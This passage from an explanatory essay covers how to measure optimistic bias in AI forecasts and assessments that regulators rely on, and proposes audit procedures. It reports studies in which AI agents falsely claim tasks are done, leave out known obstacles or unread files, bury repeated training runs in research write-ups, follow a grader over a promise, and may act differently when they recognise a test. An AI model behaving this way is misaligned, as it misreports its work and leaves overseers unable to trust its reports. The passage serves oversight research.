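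The altered questions narrow the original claims by adding a condition rather than strictly reversing them, so a forecaster can rate both versions unlikely without contradicting itself. Some of the "no" answers are also uncertain. For example, a question about an advance in metal catalysts on oxide supports was altered to require particles smaller than 2 nanometres. The answer counts as "no" because the abstract does not mention that limit, but the finding could still hold for such particles.

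Wu and colleagues also asked the models when each advance would appear. For events after the models' training data ended, every model's dates were too late on average, by 9.5 months for GPT-5.4 and 12.6 months for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For example, all the models predicted that AI agents would reach 83% on a test of computer use later than May 2026, when they actually did. Dates raise the same coding problem, because a forecast that is too late is pessimistic for a vaccine but optimistic for a dangerous capability, where it suggests that overseers have more time to prepare than they do.

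Some of this lateness comes from the choice of events. Suppose a model forecasts ten advances for mid-2025, and five arrive that year and the other five in 2028. A collection that ends in March 2026 contains only the first five. The average therefore leaves out the five forecasts that were too early, just as stocks that really recovered dropped out of the overfished group in the worldwide fisheries comparison.

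### Running an honest backtest

The most reliable test is to ask a model about events that have not happened yet and wait for the outcomes. Since that can take years, researchers usually run a backtest, in which they ask the model about past events while trying to keep the outcomes from it. Outcomes can leak through the model's training data, its search results and the choice of questions.

A language model learns from text written up to a training cutoff and may remember events from before that date. Developers publish cutoffs, but Paleka and colleagues warn that these are not guarantees. GPT-4o's stated cutoff was October 2023, but when they told the model that its cutoff was November, it correctly dated a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi to 15 November. It may have guessed, since journalists were already discussing the visit in October. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap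 of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events from after the model's release.

Many researchers look for leakage by comparing a model's scores before and after its cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) showed that this check doesn't work. The study tested five leading models only on questions with outcomes at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so that none could have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older of these questions, which the check would treat as leakage. This is probably because a model knows more about the world near its cutoff and grows out of date afterwards. Steady scores don't prove that a backtest is free of leakage either.

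Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone cannot separate leakage from the gradual fading of a model's knowledge, so an analyst needs an outside reference. One option is an older model that cannot have seen any of the outcomes. Suppose the tested model's Brier score worsens by 0.06, from 0.12 before its cutoff to 0.18 after it, while the older model's score worsens by 0.04 on the same questions, from 0.17 to 0.21. Fading then accounts for 0.04 of the tested model's change and leakage for the remaining 0.02, provided that both models' knowledge fades at the same rate. The other option is to look for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, because fading alone should raise error gradually. With these methods, Zhang and Stadie found one clear sign of leakage in current models, and no significant leakage in five models that simply comparing scores before and after the cutoff would have flagged.

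Leakage can also distort the direction of error. Suppose a model gives a 40% probability to each of 100 events and 40 of them happen, so its signed error is zero. Now suppose its training data included news reports of 20 of those 40 events, so it gives them 100%. Nobody reported the events that didn't happen, so it still gives the other 80 events 40%. Its Brier score improves from 0.24 to 0.17, but its signed error rises to +0.12.

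That is about the size of the biases Spiro measured. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as probably leaked and argued that leakage would make the measured bias too small. This is true if the models memorized what happened and what didn't happen equally well, but not if they mainly memorized what happened. The study doesn't show which is the case.

Most forecasting systems search the web, and a backtest has to restrict them to pages from before the forecast date. Search engines do this badly, because publishers update pages without changing the date and sidebars on old pages show current headlines. The ranking of results can also reflect later events. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020 and got pages on US electoral procedure, an association that few people would have made before the Capitol riot of 2021.

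Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of their system's search results leaked information from after the forecast date. A forecast may draw on many results, and if it uses 30 and leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 39%. They used another AI model to flag suspicious results, and a hand check of 502 cases found that this model missed 9 of 25 real leaks. Removing everything it flagged changed the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161, so leakage probably added little to the system's accuracy. They did not report the effect on the signed error.

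Search can also return other people's forecasts. A model that copies the price on a betting market will have the market's bias, so Alur and colleagues blocked the main market sites in tests where they did not give the model the price.

A backtest can use only questions that already have an answer, which can severely bias the signed error. Suppose there are 100 questions of the form "Will this happen within ten years?", each with a true probability of 30%. After two years, six of the events have happened and the other 94 questions are still open, so the backtest includes only six questions, all answered "yes". A calibrated forecaster who gave 30% to each question now has a signed error of −0.70. If the events are harmful, the forecaster looks far too optimistic.

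Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a set published by Halawi and colleagues in 2024 had resolved early in this way. They recommend keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. In the example, that means waiting until the ten years have passed or asking about two years instead. Alur and colleagues selected the 322 markets in their harder test by resolution date. They told the system only the official closing date, which hides the clue, but the test still leaves out the markets that were open.

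Writing questions from old news stories creates a different bias, because journalists report what happened far more often than what didn't. It also produces questions that nobody would have asked beforehand, such as whether police would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit.

### How accurate AI forecasters are now

Current systems are much more accurate than the models in Spiro's study, which did far worse than the Metaculus community. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a Metaculus contest between teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, which is statistically a tie (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by 20. A team of all 274 AI systems lost by 12 points, so adding more forecasters did not make up for their lower accuracy. Humans still took the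 top four places in the individual ranking.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion about superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. However, the human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024.

These results make it reasonable to consult AI forecasts about risks, but they do not show whether the remaining errors tend to be optimistic or pessimistic. Two teams can be equally accurate but err in opposite directions, as forecasters A and B do in the first table. The organisers already have the forecasts and outcomes, so if they labelled each question as being about a harm or a success, they could publish signed errors for each category alongside the rankings.

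### Why rare harms need hundreds of cases

Even with perfect coding and no leakage, the signed error is of little use until enough events have happened. Suppose an AI system gives each of many similar plants a 1% chance of a serious accident this year, and the true rate is 3%. The analyst wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if 1% is right, and an 80% chance of detecting the error if the rate is 3%. The normal approximation gives the number of cases needed:

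n = [(1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.842 × √(0.03 × 0.97)) / (0.03 − 0.01)]² ≈ 236

The value 1.645 is for the one-sided 5% test, and 0.842 is for the 80% chance of detection. With these values, the analyst needs roughly 240 independent cases. A regulator with 20 plants would take 12 years to collect them, at one case per plant per year.

The approximation slightly underestimates the number of cases needed, because it treats a small count of accidents as a continuous quantity. In 240 cases, the analyst should expect 2.4 accidents at a 1% rate and 7.2 at a 3% rate. By an exact binomial calculation, rejecting the 1% figure takes at least six accidents, and six or more would occur only 73% of the time at the 3% rate. The chance of detection reaches 80%, to the nearest tenth of a percent, at 262 cases. At 263 cases the threshold rises to seven accidents, so the chance of detection falls and doesn't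 return to 80% until about 300 cases. For a stated risk of 0.1% and a true risk of 0.3%, the approximation gives about 2,400 cases.

Cases are often not independent, which further raises the number needed. If 20 plants use the same faulty valve, one hot summer could cause several accidents, but the analyst would learn about only one valve. Paleka and colleagues make the same point about political forecasts, many of which depend on a single election, and recommend testing over several separate periods.

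The Brier score barely penalizes underestimating the risk of a rare accident. If the true rate is 3%, a forecaster who says 3% has an expected score of 0.0291, and one who says 1% has an expected score of 0.0295, where lower is better. A developer who tunes a system to improve its average score therefore has almost no reason to fix a threefold underestimate.

Tuning a forecasting system may create a directional bias. To counter hedging, Alur and colleagues push their system's forecasts away from 50% by multiplying the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), by √3. This turns 70% into 81%, and it improved the system's Brier score on ForecastBench from 0.1140 to 0.1076. It also turns 3% into 0.24%. That correction is right if the system had hedged a tiny risk up to 3%, but if 3% was accurate, the corrected forecast is too low by a factor of 12. Most of the improvement came from forecasts of 20% to 40% and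 60% to 80%, so the better score is little evidence that the correction is safe for rare accidents.

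## Checking AI advice for oversight when outcomes come late

Much of the AI advice that overseers use has no set date when it can be checked, unlike a forecast about a dam that an analyst can score at the end of the year. If a summary of 300 incident reports leaves out the worst one, the regulator finds out only when somebody reads the reports. If an AI grader passes unsafe software, the fault may appear years later or never. A way to measure optimistic bias without waiting for outcomes would therefore be useful, and one recent benchmark is intended to provide it.

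### A benchmark without outcomes

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, gave 16 language models from eight companies 60 short scenarios about study, work, business, health habits, public policy and everyday life. One is about a student who has attended most classes but feels unsure of some topics. They asked each model for the probability that the student passes the exam and, in a separate question, for the probability that the student does not pass. They then calculated a score called Skew, in percentage points:

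Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

A model counts as optimistic if its average Skew over the 60 scenarios is positive. Fourteen of the 16 models were optimistic, with averages from +4.2 (Gemini Pro 3.1) to +16.6 (GLM-4.7-flash). The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), were pessimistic. When a scenario stated the rate, for example that a university accepts 25% of applicants, the models repeated it and Skew was zero.

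### What Skew measures

Without the brackets, the formula is:

Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

Swapping the answers for success and failure doesn't change the Skew. In one pair of answers, GPT-5.4 gave the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing, for a Skew of −8. If those numbers were reversed, the Skew would still be −8, even though the model would expect the student to fail. Cho and Koshiyama introduce their method with a model that gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. Most people would call those answers hopeful, but their Skew is −15, lower than the average for any of the 16 models.

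Skew is twice the lean towards "yes" that an analyst finds by also asking a question in reverse. It measures how readily a model agrees with whatever outcome the question names. Cho and Koshiyama write that their design separates optimism from this kind of agreement, but agreement raises both answers and so would produce a positive Skew.

To measure optimism, an analyst can subtract the lean, which is half of Skew, from P(success) and compare the result with the true rate:

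balanced estimate of success = (P(success) + 100 − P(failure)) / 2

The true chances in this table are invented.

| P(success) | P(failure) | Skew | Balanced estimate of success | True chance of success | Optimistic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 40 | +40 |
| 70 | 15 | −15 | 77.5 | 60 | +17.5 |
| 15 | 70 | −15 | 22.5 | 60 | −37.5 |
| 65 | 65 | +30 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The answers in the top row are perfectly consistent but twice as optimistic as they should be. The answers in the bottom row have the highest Skew but no optimistic error.

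Cho and Koshiyama wrote the benchmark's own scenarios to have no computable answer, so nobody can fill in the true chances for them. They acknowledge that Skew measures consistency, not accuracy. The balanced estimate can still be used to compare models, and an appendix gives the necessary averages for six of them.

| Model | Average P(success) | Average P(failure) | Skew | Balanced estimate of success |
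|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 46.7 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51.3 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47.3 |

Haiku and Gemini Pro count as optimistic only because they gave high probabilities of failure. Their balanced estimates are slightly lower than that of Sonnet, the most "pessimistic" of the 16 models. The six balanced estimates are within 5 points of each other, while the Skew scores span almost 21. These averages come from a pilot with five runs per question, so a one-point gap between two models means little. Cho and Koshiyama attribute GPT-5.4-mini's score to "joint inflation rather than directional optimism", but still count the model among the fourteen.

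### Base models and chat models

The benchmark's other main result comes from Cho and Koshiyama's comparison of 11 base models with their chat versions. A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers turn it into a chat model through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and give answers that people like. All five Qwen chat versions had a lower Skew than their base models, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, while all four Llama chat versions had a higher one, by 15.2 to 40.9 points.

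This is fairly good evidence that post-training changes how readily a model agrees with a question, and that different companies' methods change it in opposite directions. The evidence is weaker for the two larger Llama models, because only about 60% of the base versions' answers were in a usable format. It doesn't show that post-training makes models hopeful, because testing that would require separate averages for success and failure in each pair. A lower Skew is not always an improvement. Qwen3-14B went from +16.1 to −0.1, which is almost perfectly consistent, but Qwen3-1.7B went from −12.4 to −21.4, which is further from consistency.

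Cho and Koshiyama also had seven models rate, from 0 to 100, how strongly they would recommend an action and how strongly they would recommend the alternative. Six had a negative Skew, which Cho and Koshiyama describe as caution. Llama 3.3 had the lowest, at −69.6. This means its two ratings averaged about 15, so it tended to advise against both acting and not acting. An overseer can't tell from this score whether the model's recommendations are cautious.

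A smaller experiment in the study is more useful for oversight. Adding one sentence of good news to a scenario, rather than one of bad news, raised the estimates by 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet. Some of that difference is reasonable because the sentence is evidence. But whoever writes the case file, often the company seeking approval, therefore has a lot of influence over the AI's assessment.

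### Training that rewards a favorable report

Scientists at the Canadian fisheries department worked under institutional pressure. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually another program, scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If the grader can't distinguish a finished job from a false claim that the job is finished, both earn the same score, and the false claim is easier to produce.

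Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured how far a model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They used early and late versions from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and company leaders prefer honesty, and a second copy on documents with the two reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that forced a choice between finishing it and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

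| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 points to 78. This shows that the model learned to follow the grader, which is different from optimism. The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader wanted honesty, and a model trained with a grader that rewarded gloomy reports would presumably write gloomy ones. An overseer should therefore ask the developer what score a truthful report of failure earned during training. The result comes from unreleased versions in a test built to force the choice, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a finished product breaks promises.

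OpenAI's newest models provide more direct evidence. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's safety documentation, relays OpenAI's finding that both models were more likely than their predecessor "to omit known obstacles", such as a missing file, "when reporting their work". According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the increase appeared in two tests, and extra instructions in its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduced the omissions. These omissions are optimistic errors in the full sense because they make the work look better than it is.

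In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) found exaggerated results in AI-written research. Their research group, Epoch AI, gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of computing time each to invent a better training method. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. After Owen and Bye adjusted for its slower training, Sol's method achieved about 15% of the gain of a method that human researchers had published. They leave open whether the models were cheating or confused, but in either case someone who relied on the write-up would overestimate the method.

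### Preferring one's own work

Epoch AI also tested models on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the models preferred their own output to better human work, a bias researchers call self-preference. This bias makes a model's grade too optimistic when it grades its own safety plan, but may make the grade too pessimistic when it grades a competitor's. Self-preference is therefore similar to optimistic bias but not the same, and an overseer has to know whose work the model was grading.

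A model may also prefer its own work because that work really is better. As *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes, a simple difference between grades can mix bias with quality, so an analyst needs an outside standard. Suppose an AI judge gives its own safety plans an average of 8 out of 10 and another company's plans 6. Human experts who don't know the source of the plans give them 7 and 6.5. The self-preference is:

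(8 − 6) − (7 − 6.5) = 1.5

The optimistic error for the judge's own plans is smaller, at 8 − 7 = 1 point, and the other half point comes from grading the competitor too harshly. Switching to a stronger judge may not help. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues in which more advanced models did not show less self-preference.

Whether an error is optimistic can depend on the reader. In an earlier round of Epoch AI's tests, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. This made the models look less capable than they were, which would have been too pessimistic for a company choosing a model to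 buy but too optimistic for an overseer worried about dangerous capabilities.

### What agents report about their own tasks

The evidence for optimism is strongest for AI agents' reports on their own work, because a checker can compare the report with the files. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorted false or misleading claims by type, and 235 of them (69.3%) overstated what the agent had achieved. In one case the agent had in fact passed 225 tests when it reported "Done", but the job was unfinished because it had sent the code to a different place from the one the user's request depended on.

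In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents had to review sets of files and left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, in which the agent either claimed a full review or did not mention the unread files.

How often AI agents falsely report that a task is complete depends heavily on the circumstances. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) tested how accurately agents report progress during a task. When the researchers took away a tool that the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system, the share of false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, even though the task was equally unfinished in both cases.

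These percentages are easy to misread, because an agent can overstate success only on a task that failed and understate it only on a task that succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* illustrates the point. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that use simulated phone and computer apps, and found that 75.8% of the failures came with a claim of success, among agents that state explicitly when they have finished. A study of failures alone can find no error in the other direction. Suppose an agent attempts 200 tasks, of which 160 succeed and 40 fail. It reports success on 30 of the failures and failure on 10 of the successes:

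| | Agent reports success | Agent reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Task succeeded (160) | 150 | 10 |
| Task failed (40) | 30 | 10 |

The agent falsely claimed success in three-quarters of its failures. It reported 180 successes when there were 160, so its overall lean is 10 percentage points. An overseer who reads a report of success should expect it to be false one time in six (30 out of 180). All three figures are correct, but an overseer usually needs the last one.

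### Proposal: dated records and random audits

The rest of this section proposes a procedure that combines the fisheries checks with the AI studies above. Nobody has tested it as a whole. Suppose a regulator uses an AI system to assess 1,000 software updates for power plants every quarter and pass or flag each one.

The regulator should store each assessment on the day the AI system produces it, with the exact model version, the question and the unedited answer. The record should contain a copy of the evidence, not just a link, because pages change and a single sentence can move an estimate by 20 points. It should also include what the regulator did in response to the assessment.

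Engineers then inspect a random sample of the updates. If they inspected only the updates that the AI system flagged, the only mistakes they could find would be false alarms, so the system would look too pessimistic no matter how many faulty updates it had passed. Investigating only the updates that caused accidents would make it look too optimistic. The sample should also include easy cases, because *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found more false claims of success on easier tasks.

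The regulator should draw the sample after the AI system has answered, and the engineers should reach their own verdict before they see the system's. The engineers also need to inspect the software itself. A second AI system that only reads the agent's record is a poor substitute, because AI judges tend to mistake the same surface signs, such as a long and complicated series of actions, for success.

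Inspecting more of the dangerous cases makes sense, as long as the analyst corrects for it. Suppose 100 of the updates control safety equipment and 900 are routine. The engineers inspect 50 of the safety updates and find that the AI system wrongly passed 5. They inspect 45 of the routine ones and find 1. That is 6 out of 95, or about 6%. But each inspected safety update stands for 2 and each routine one for 20:

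(5 × 2 + 1 × 20) / 1,000 = 3%

The estimate is rough because two-thirds of it depends on one routine update. A sample with no errors also doesn't rule out a low error rate. If the system wrongly passed 3% of all updates, a random sample of 100 would still include none of those errors about one time in 20.

### Cases with known answers

Random audits find few faults when faults are rare, so the regulator can add cases whose answers are known, such as an old update in which engineers later found a fault, or a sound update in which they planted one. The overclaiming study used planted defects, and agents that overclaimed were more likely to miss them than agents that opened every file. Some cases should be impossible to complete, for instance because a file is missing, since agents' reports were least reliable on such cases.

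The set needs sound updates as well as faulty ones, because a system that flags everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Suppose the AI system passes 15 of 50 faulty updates and flags 5 of 50 sound ones. It misses 30% of the faults and raises false alarms on 10% of the sound updates. If 4% of the 1,000 real updates are faulty, the same rates give:

| | Number | Passed | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
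| Faulty updates | 40 | 12 | 28 |
| Sound updates | 960 | 864 | 96 |

The system flags 124 updates when only 40 are faulty, so its estimate of the overall failure rate is about three times too high. An analyst who looked only at that total would call the system pessimistic, although it let 12 faulty updates into power plants. The regulator should therefore measure how often the system passes faulty updates separately from how often it flags sound ones.

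Known-answer cases contain only the kinds of fault that somebody thought of, so they can't replace the random audits. The regulator also has to keep them secret and renew them, because a case that has appeared in a model's training data tests only the model's memory.

### Old cases with the evidence cut short

For questions that take years to settle, the regulator can test the AI system on old cases. Suppose an investigation into a cracked turbine lasted a year. The analyst gives the system only the documents from the first three months and asks for the probability that the turbine will fail, then repeats this with the first six months of documents and the first nine. If the probability tends to rise across cases as the system gets more evidence, the early assessments were too optimistic.

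Testing an AI model on past cases resembles a peel of a stock model, except that the AI model may have seen the outcomes in training. The AI model must therefore predate the outcomes, which means using either recent cases or an old model.

The analyst also has to rerun the cases that ended well. If an assessor is calibrated, its probabilities rise in some cases and fall in others, and the changes average zero. Take 100 turbines, each with a 10% chance of failure. Ten fail, and their probability goes from 10% to 100%, while for the other 90 it drops to zero:

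0.10 × (+90) + 0.90 × (−10) = 0

Someone who reran only the ten failures would see the probability rise by 90 points every time and conclude that a perfectly calibrated system was badly biased.

### A rho for AI assessments

The regulator can summarise the results with a statistic like Mohn's rho. For each quarter, the table gives the AI system's first estimate of the share of faulty updates and the later figure that replaces it.

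| Quarter | First estimate | Later figure | Understated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 4% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 3% | 4% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 2% | 4% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4% | 5% | 0.20 |

The last column adds up to 1.45, and dividing by four gives 0.36, so the AI system understated the failure rate by 36% on average. Mohn's formula would give −0.36, but failures are harmful and understating them is optimistic, so the optimistic error is +0.36.

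If the later figure comes from random inspections, 0.36 is an estimate of the real error. If it comes from the same AI system with more documents, 0.36 measures only how much the system revised its own answers. A system that always reported half the true rate would then have a rho of zero, as would a stock model that is always wrong by the same proportion.

Averaging logs, as in the worldwide fisheries comparison, gives an understatement of 38%. The result is nearly the same because all four errors have the same sign.

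The sample size determines whether the figure could be due to chance. If engineers inspect 100 updates per quarter and the first estimates are right, they should expect 11 faulty ones over the year. The later figures correspond to 17, and chance alone would produce 17 or more about 6% of the time. With 500 inspections per quarter, the counts would be 55 and 85, and the probability of getting 85 or more by chance would be below 0.1%.

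A regulator who needs a correction immediately can divide the next estimate by 1 − 0.36, as in the rho adjustment for fish stocks. An estimate of 3% becomes 4.7%. The adjustment has the same weaknesses as in fisheries, and the regulator should remove it as soon as the developer fixes the cause of the bias, or later estimates will be corrected twice.

### When to review and when to halt

The regulator should write down beforehand which results will lead to action. In 1986 the committee for northern cod accepted much of the criticism of its estimates but then repeated the same estimates. A regulator with a backlog of updates will find it just as easy to explain away a bad quarter.

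Suppose the AI system reports that 3% of updates are faulty and engineers inspect a random 100 each quarter. The regulator could start a human review at 7 or more faulty updates and halt at 10 or more. A halt here means that people assess every update until a new sample gives an acceptable result. The binomial distribution shows how often each rule would apply:

| True share of faulty updates | Chance of a review in a quarter | Chance of a halt in a quarter |
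|---|---|---|
| 3%, as reported | 3% | 0.1% |
| 6% | 39% | 8% |
| 10% | 88% | 55% |

If the true share is twice the reported one, the regulator will probably not notice in any single quarter, but has an 86% chance of starting at least one review within a year. If the report is right, the chance of an unnecessary review within the year is 12%. A lower threshold would catch the error sooner but cause more false alarms, and the unequal-cost rule is one way to set it. A halt also carries risks, because some of the updates it delays fix security flaws.

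A small, steady bias might never produce seven faulty updates in a quarter, so the regulator could also start a review when the inspected rate is higher than the reported rate four quarters in a row. If the errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, this would happen one time in 16. A single missed fault that could have killed someone should also start a review, regardless of the count.

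### Where the comparison with fish stocks breaks down

Scientists may use the same stock model for a decade, but developers replace AI models within months. Owen and Bye had to test additional models because new ones came out after they designed their task and before they published the results. A rho from last year's model may not apply to this year's, even if the two seem similar. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but omitted obstacles more often. When the model changes, the regulator should run the old and new versions on the same stored cases, just as a fisheries agency should run its old model on the new data. The regulator should still do the audits even if the old model had a low rho.

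AI assessments also cover very different cases, whereas fisheries scientists assess the same stock year after year. If an AI is too optimistic about software faults and too pessimistic about turbine cracks, the two biases could cancel in an average. The analyst should therefore pool only similar cases, though having fewer cases makes the estimate less certain.

Advice can also change the outcome it predicts. If an AI system gives a valve a 60% chance of leaking and the operator replaces it, there is no leak, and the warning looks too pessimistic. Acting on warnings makes the system seem more pessimistic than it is, and an analyst who adjusts for this apparent bias will make it too optimistic. Fisheries scientists can account for the effect of advice on catches by putting the actual catch into a hindcast test. The regulator has no equivalent calculation for the valve, but can have the old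 one inspected after its removal and exclude the case if the inspection is inconclusive.

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it does in ordinary use, as peralice (2026) tentatively found in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. Results from real cases therefore deserve more weight than results from planted ones.

The audits could add to the problem if the developer trains the next model on the engineers' verdicts, because the engineers would then be the model's grader. A fish population doesn't respond to its assessment, but a model trained this way would. If Højmark and colleagues are right, it may learn what the engineers look for instead of learning to report faults more honestly, and its rho would fall in either case. The regulator should withhold some of the audit results from the developer and have different engineers, using different methods,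 inspect part of each sample.
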